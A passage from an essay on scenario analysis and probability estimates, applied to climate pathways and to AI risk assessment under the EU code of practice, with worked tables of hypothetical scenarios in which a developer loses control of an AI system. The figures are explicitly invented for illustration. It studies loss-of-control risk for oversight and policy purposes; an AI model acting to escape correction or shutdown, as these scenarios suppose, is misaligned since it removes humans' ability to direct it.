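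The 2% applies only if emissions follow the medium path. Calculating an overall chance of 4°C also requires a probability for each range of emissions, which Van Vuuren and colleagues decline to give. Some researchers have produced probabilistic emissions projections, but with methods and judgements that the research community doesn't widely share. Van Vuuren and colleagues do expect their highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between, and they leave the rest as a research question. A ranking like this is a reasonable minimum, and it would have been enough to stop anyone calling RCP8.5 the expected path.

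A single line on a graph of emissions has a probability of practically zero, because actual emissions will never match it exactly. Anyone who attaches probabilities to scenarios can more usefully estimate how likely emissions are to be at least that high.

### What AI risk assessments have to contain

The European Union asks developers of the most capable AI models for both scenarios and probabilities through its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission released the Code on 10 July 2025 (CSET, 2025). By February 2026 it had 29 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft (*GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, 2026).

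The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers to write scenarios for each serious risk, in "appropriate" number and detail, use them to model how the harm could come about, and then estimate the harm's probability and severity. Every signatory must assess four risks, including loss of control, which the chapter defines as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

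The probability therefore applies to the risk as a whole, and individual scenarios don't need one. That is the right approach, but the rules give developers a lot of freedom in how they report the estimate. A developer may give a percentage and a sum in euros, or a phrase such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". One reader can take "unlikely" to mean 20% and another 2%. The rule on estimates also doesn't require developers to state how much of the probability comes from routes outside the written scenarios, so a developer could add up the probabilities of two scenarios and present the sum as the probability of the whole risk.

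The choice of scenarios also affects whether a developer needs independent outside testing. A developer can skip this testing for a risk if its new model is "similarly safe" to an older one. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks and have no known differences that would materially raise the risk, and the developer must not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario for it. A company that imagines few scenarios will find this last condition easier to meet.

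The chapter has stricter requirements for dates. Developers must estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk category than any they already have. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

Company policies tend to rely on thresholds instead. Chin (2025) notes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that leading AI companies' frameworks generally assess what a model can do. METR (2025) wrote an example framework for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the EU chapter. An earlier METR version takes into account the scale and probability of harm, along with test results and safety margins, but its example of an unacceptable level of risk is a capability, a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks by itself.

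A threshold like that is easier to check than a probability, because a test can show whether the model breaks into a network but not how likely a catastrophe is. But setting the threshold still requires a probability judgement, since someone has to decide that this capability makes the harm likely enough to matter.

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) review methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biology laboratories. They treat scenario analysis as a way to find risks, and strongly recommend the Delphi technique for estimating likelihoods. In this technique, experts forecast separately, often anonymously, and a coordinator collates the answers. Koessler and Schuett only "encourage" cross-impact analysis, which both finds risks and estimates their likelihoods.

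### Who should list the risks

*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) compared the risks that AI agents, experts and laypeople identified for four uses of AI. These ranged from chatbot companions, which already exist, to a hypothetical app that matches people seeking assisted dying with providers. Six agents, each with a different attitude to AI, listed the immediate consequences of each use, then the consequences of those, and finally the effects on society. The researchers ran this 30 times per use, which gave 27 to 47 distinct risks for each. Then 42 experts and 42 laypeople did the same exercise, some with AI help.

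The agents covered more of the wide-reaching risks. The experts named fewer, and their risks were typically narrower, but other experts judged them more likely. Laypeople raised more emotionally charged concerns, which were also mostly narrow. Fröhling and colleagues suggest using agents for breadth and people for judgement.

"More likely" here is a rating on a five-point scale, and different groups of experts rated the agents' and the people's risks, so a gap between the two sets could partly reflect differences between the raters. The study doesn't show which risks will occur. It does support asking for likelihood, severity and breadth separately, as the researchers did, since a list that scores well on one can score badly on another.

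The old objection that lists are never complete still applies here. New risks and benefits stopped appearing after about 20 runs, but this shows the limit of this model's output, not that the list covered every risk. In a pilot without assigned attitudes, over 90% of the consequences in the agents' final round were risks. A team that took the share of bad futures on such a list as a probability would be measuring the instructions it gave the model.

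### A way to report both

The following procedure keeps the story and the number apart for as long as possible.

1. **Write the headline claim so that somebody can later say whether it came true.** "Humans lose control of AI" is too vague. A better version is: "Before 2036, a company will confirm, or an official inquiry will find, that for at least a week it tried and failed to correct or switch off one of its own AI systems." This misses cases that nobody discovers, which is the price of being able to check.

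2. **Collect probabilities before anyone reads the story.** Ask people who didn't write it for the headline claim first, then for each part. Ask for ranges as well as best guesses. Afterwards, show them the story, ask about the headline claim again, and publish both answers. If the second is higher, ask whether the story showed them a route they had overlooked.

3. **Check the arithmetic.** No scenario can be more probable than its least likely part. There is a floor too, which catches people who multiply too eagerly: a scenario with n parts is at least as probable as the sum of their probabilities minus (n − 1). In the model, Gradual, Race and Held have probabilities of 82.3%, 62.6% and 89.4%, so the three together must have at least 34.3%. An expert who accepts those figures and gives the combination 20% has made a mistake.

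4. **Include a scenario with a shock.** The AI 2027 team found how easily a story made of likely steps becomes too smooth. Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, adds a one-off disturbance to a cross-impact analysis and measures how far it pushes each step from a consistent state. Consistency is a poor reason to reject such a scenario, because an upheaval is a period when the parts do not fit.

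5. **Report consistency, probability and severity in separate columns,** and give a probability for everything that the team did not write up.

6. **Score the results when the date arrives.** Score the parts as well, because a single claim says little. If a team gives twenty unrelated claims 10% each and none comes true, that would happen 12% of the time if the team is right and 54% of the time if the true figure is 3%. The EU chapter gives developers a reason to keep such records, since their safety margins must allow for the past accuracy of similar assessments.

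Suppose the team writes up three stories in the eight-scenario model: Fast–Race–Lost, Gradual–Agree–Held, and Gradual–Race–Held with a shock. The shock is the theft of a leading model, which has a 30% chance whatever else happens. The severity ratings and probabilities are invented.

| | Coherence ratio | Least likely part | Probability | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Headline claim: a developer loses control** | – | – | **10.6%** | Very high |
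| Fast–Race–Lost | 4.0 | Lost, 10.6% | 4.7% | Very high |
| Gradual–Agree–Held | 1.24 | Agree, 37.4% | 34.0% | Low |
| Gradual–Race–Held, with a theft | 0.92 | Theft, 30% | 12.8% | Medium |
| Not written up, control lost | – | – | 5.9% | Very high |
| Not written up, control kept | – | – | 42.6% | Mostly low |

The last five rows add up to 100%, and nearly half of the probability lies outside the three stories. Adding the theft leaves the coherence ratio at 0.92 because the theft is independent of everything else. The story with the theft is still almost three times as probable as Fast–Race–Lost.

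In a real report the decimals would be false precision, but giving a range is better than leaving the numbers out. The model's base odds of Lost against Held are 1 to 9. If some experts say 1 to 4 and others 1 to 19, the probability of the headline claim ranges from 21% down to 5%, and that of Fast–Race–Lost from 9% to 2%. Whichever odds one picks, Fast–Race–Lost accounts for 44% of the risk, so the experts could agree on its share of the risk while disagreeing about the total.

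### Are coherent forecasters more accurate?

The arithmetic check is worth doing only if fixing incoherent estimates improves them, which it always does in one narrow sense. Forecasts are usually scored with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and what happened, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set scores better whatever happens.

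Take the analyst who gave the five-detail story 10% and the short statement 5%. The nearest coherent estimate gives both 7.5%. These are the Brier scores, added over the two claims:

| What happens | 10% and 5% | 7.5% and 7.5% |
|---|---|---|
| The story comes true | 1.7125 | 1.7113 |
| A developer loses control in another way | 0.9125 | 0.8613 |
| No developer loses control | 0.0125 | 0.0113 |

The revised estimate scores better in every row, but only slightly, and only against the analyst's own earlier numbers. Someone who gives the story 50% and the short statement 60% is also coherent, but will score 0.61 if nothing happens, about fifty times worse than the incoherent analyst.

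Experiments can test whether coherent *people* are more accurate. In a 2011 study, Guanchun Wang and colleagues used nearly half a million probability estimates from about 16,000 people about the 2008 US presidential election, including estimates for combinations of events. The combined forecast was more accurate when they gave more weight to people whose answers were more coherent. Coherence was probably a sign of something else that also helps with forecasting, such as care or skill with numbers.

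Daniel Paleka and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models in 2024. They asked models for the probabilities of logically related events and measured how inconsistent the answers were. Models with more consistent answers also tended to forecast more accurately on questions whose answers later became known. More capable models may be better at both, so this doesn't show that training a model to be consistent would make it a better forecaster.

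More coherent forecasters can also be less accurate. In Tetlock's research, foxes were more accurate than hedgehogs overall, but scenario exercises pushed the sum of the foxes' probabilities further above 100%. A coherence check just after such an exercise would have favoured the hedgehogs.

Elections and news questions resolve within months, and people have long experience of them. None of this evidence comes from forecasts of unprecedented events ten years away. A team can check those forecasts for coherence now, while nobody can score a forecast about 2035 before then. The check will catch an expert who rates the story as more probable than the short statement it includes. It can't help choose between a 5% and a 21% probability of losing control, because both are coherent.
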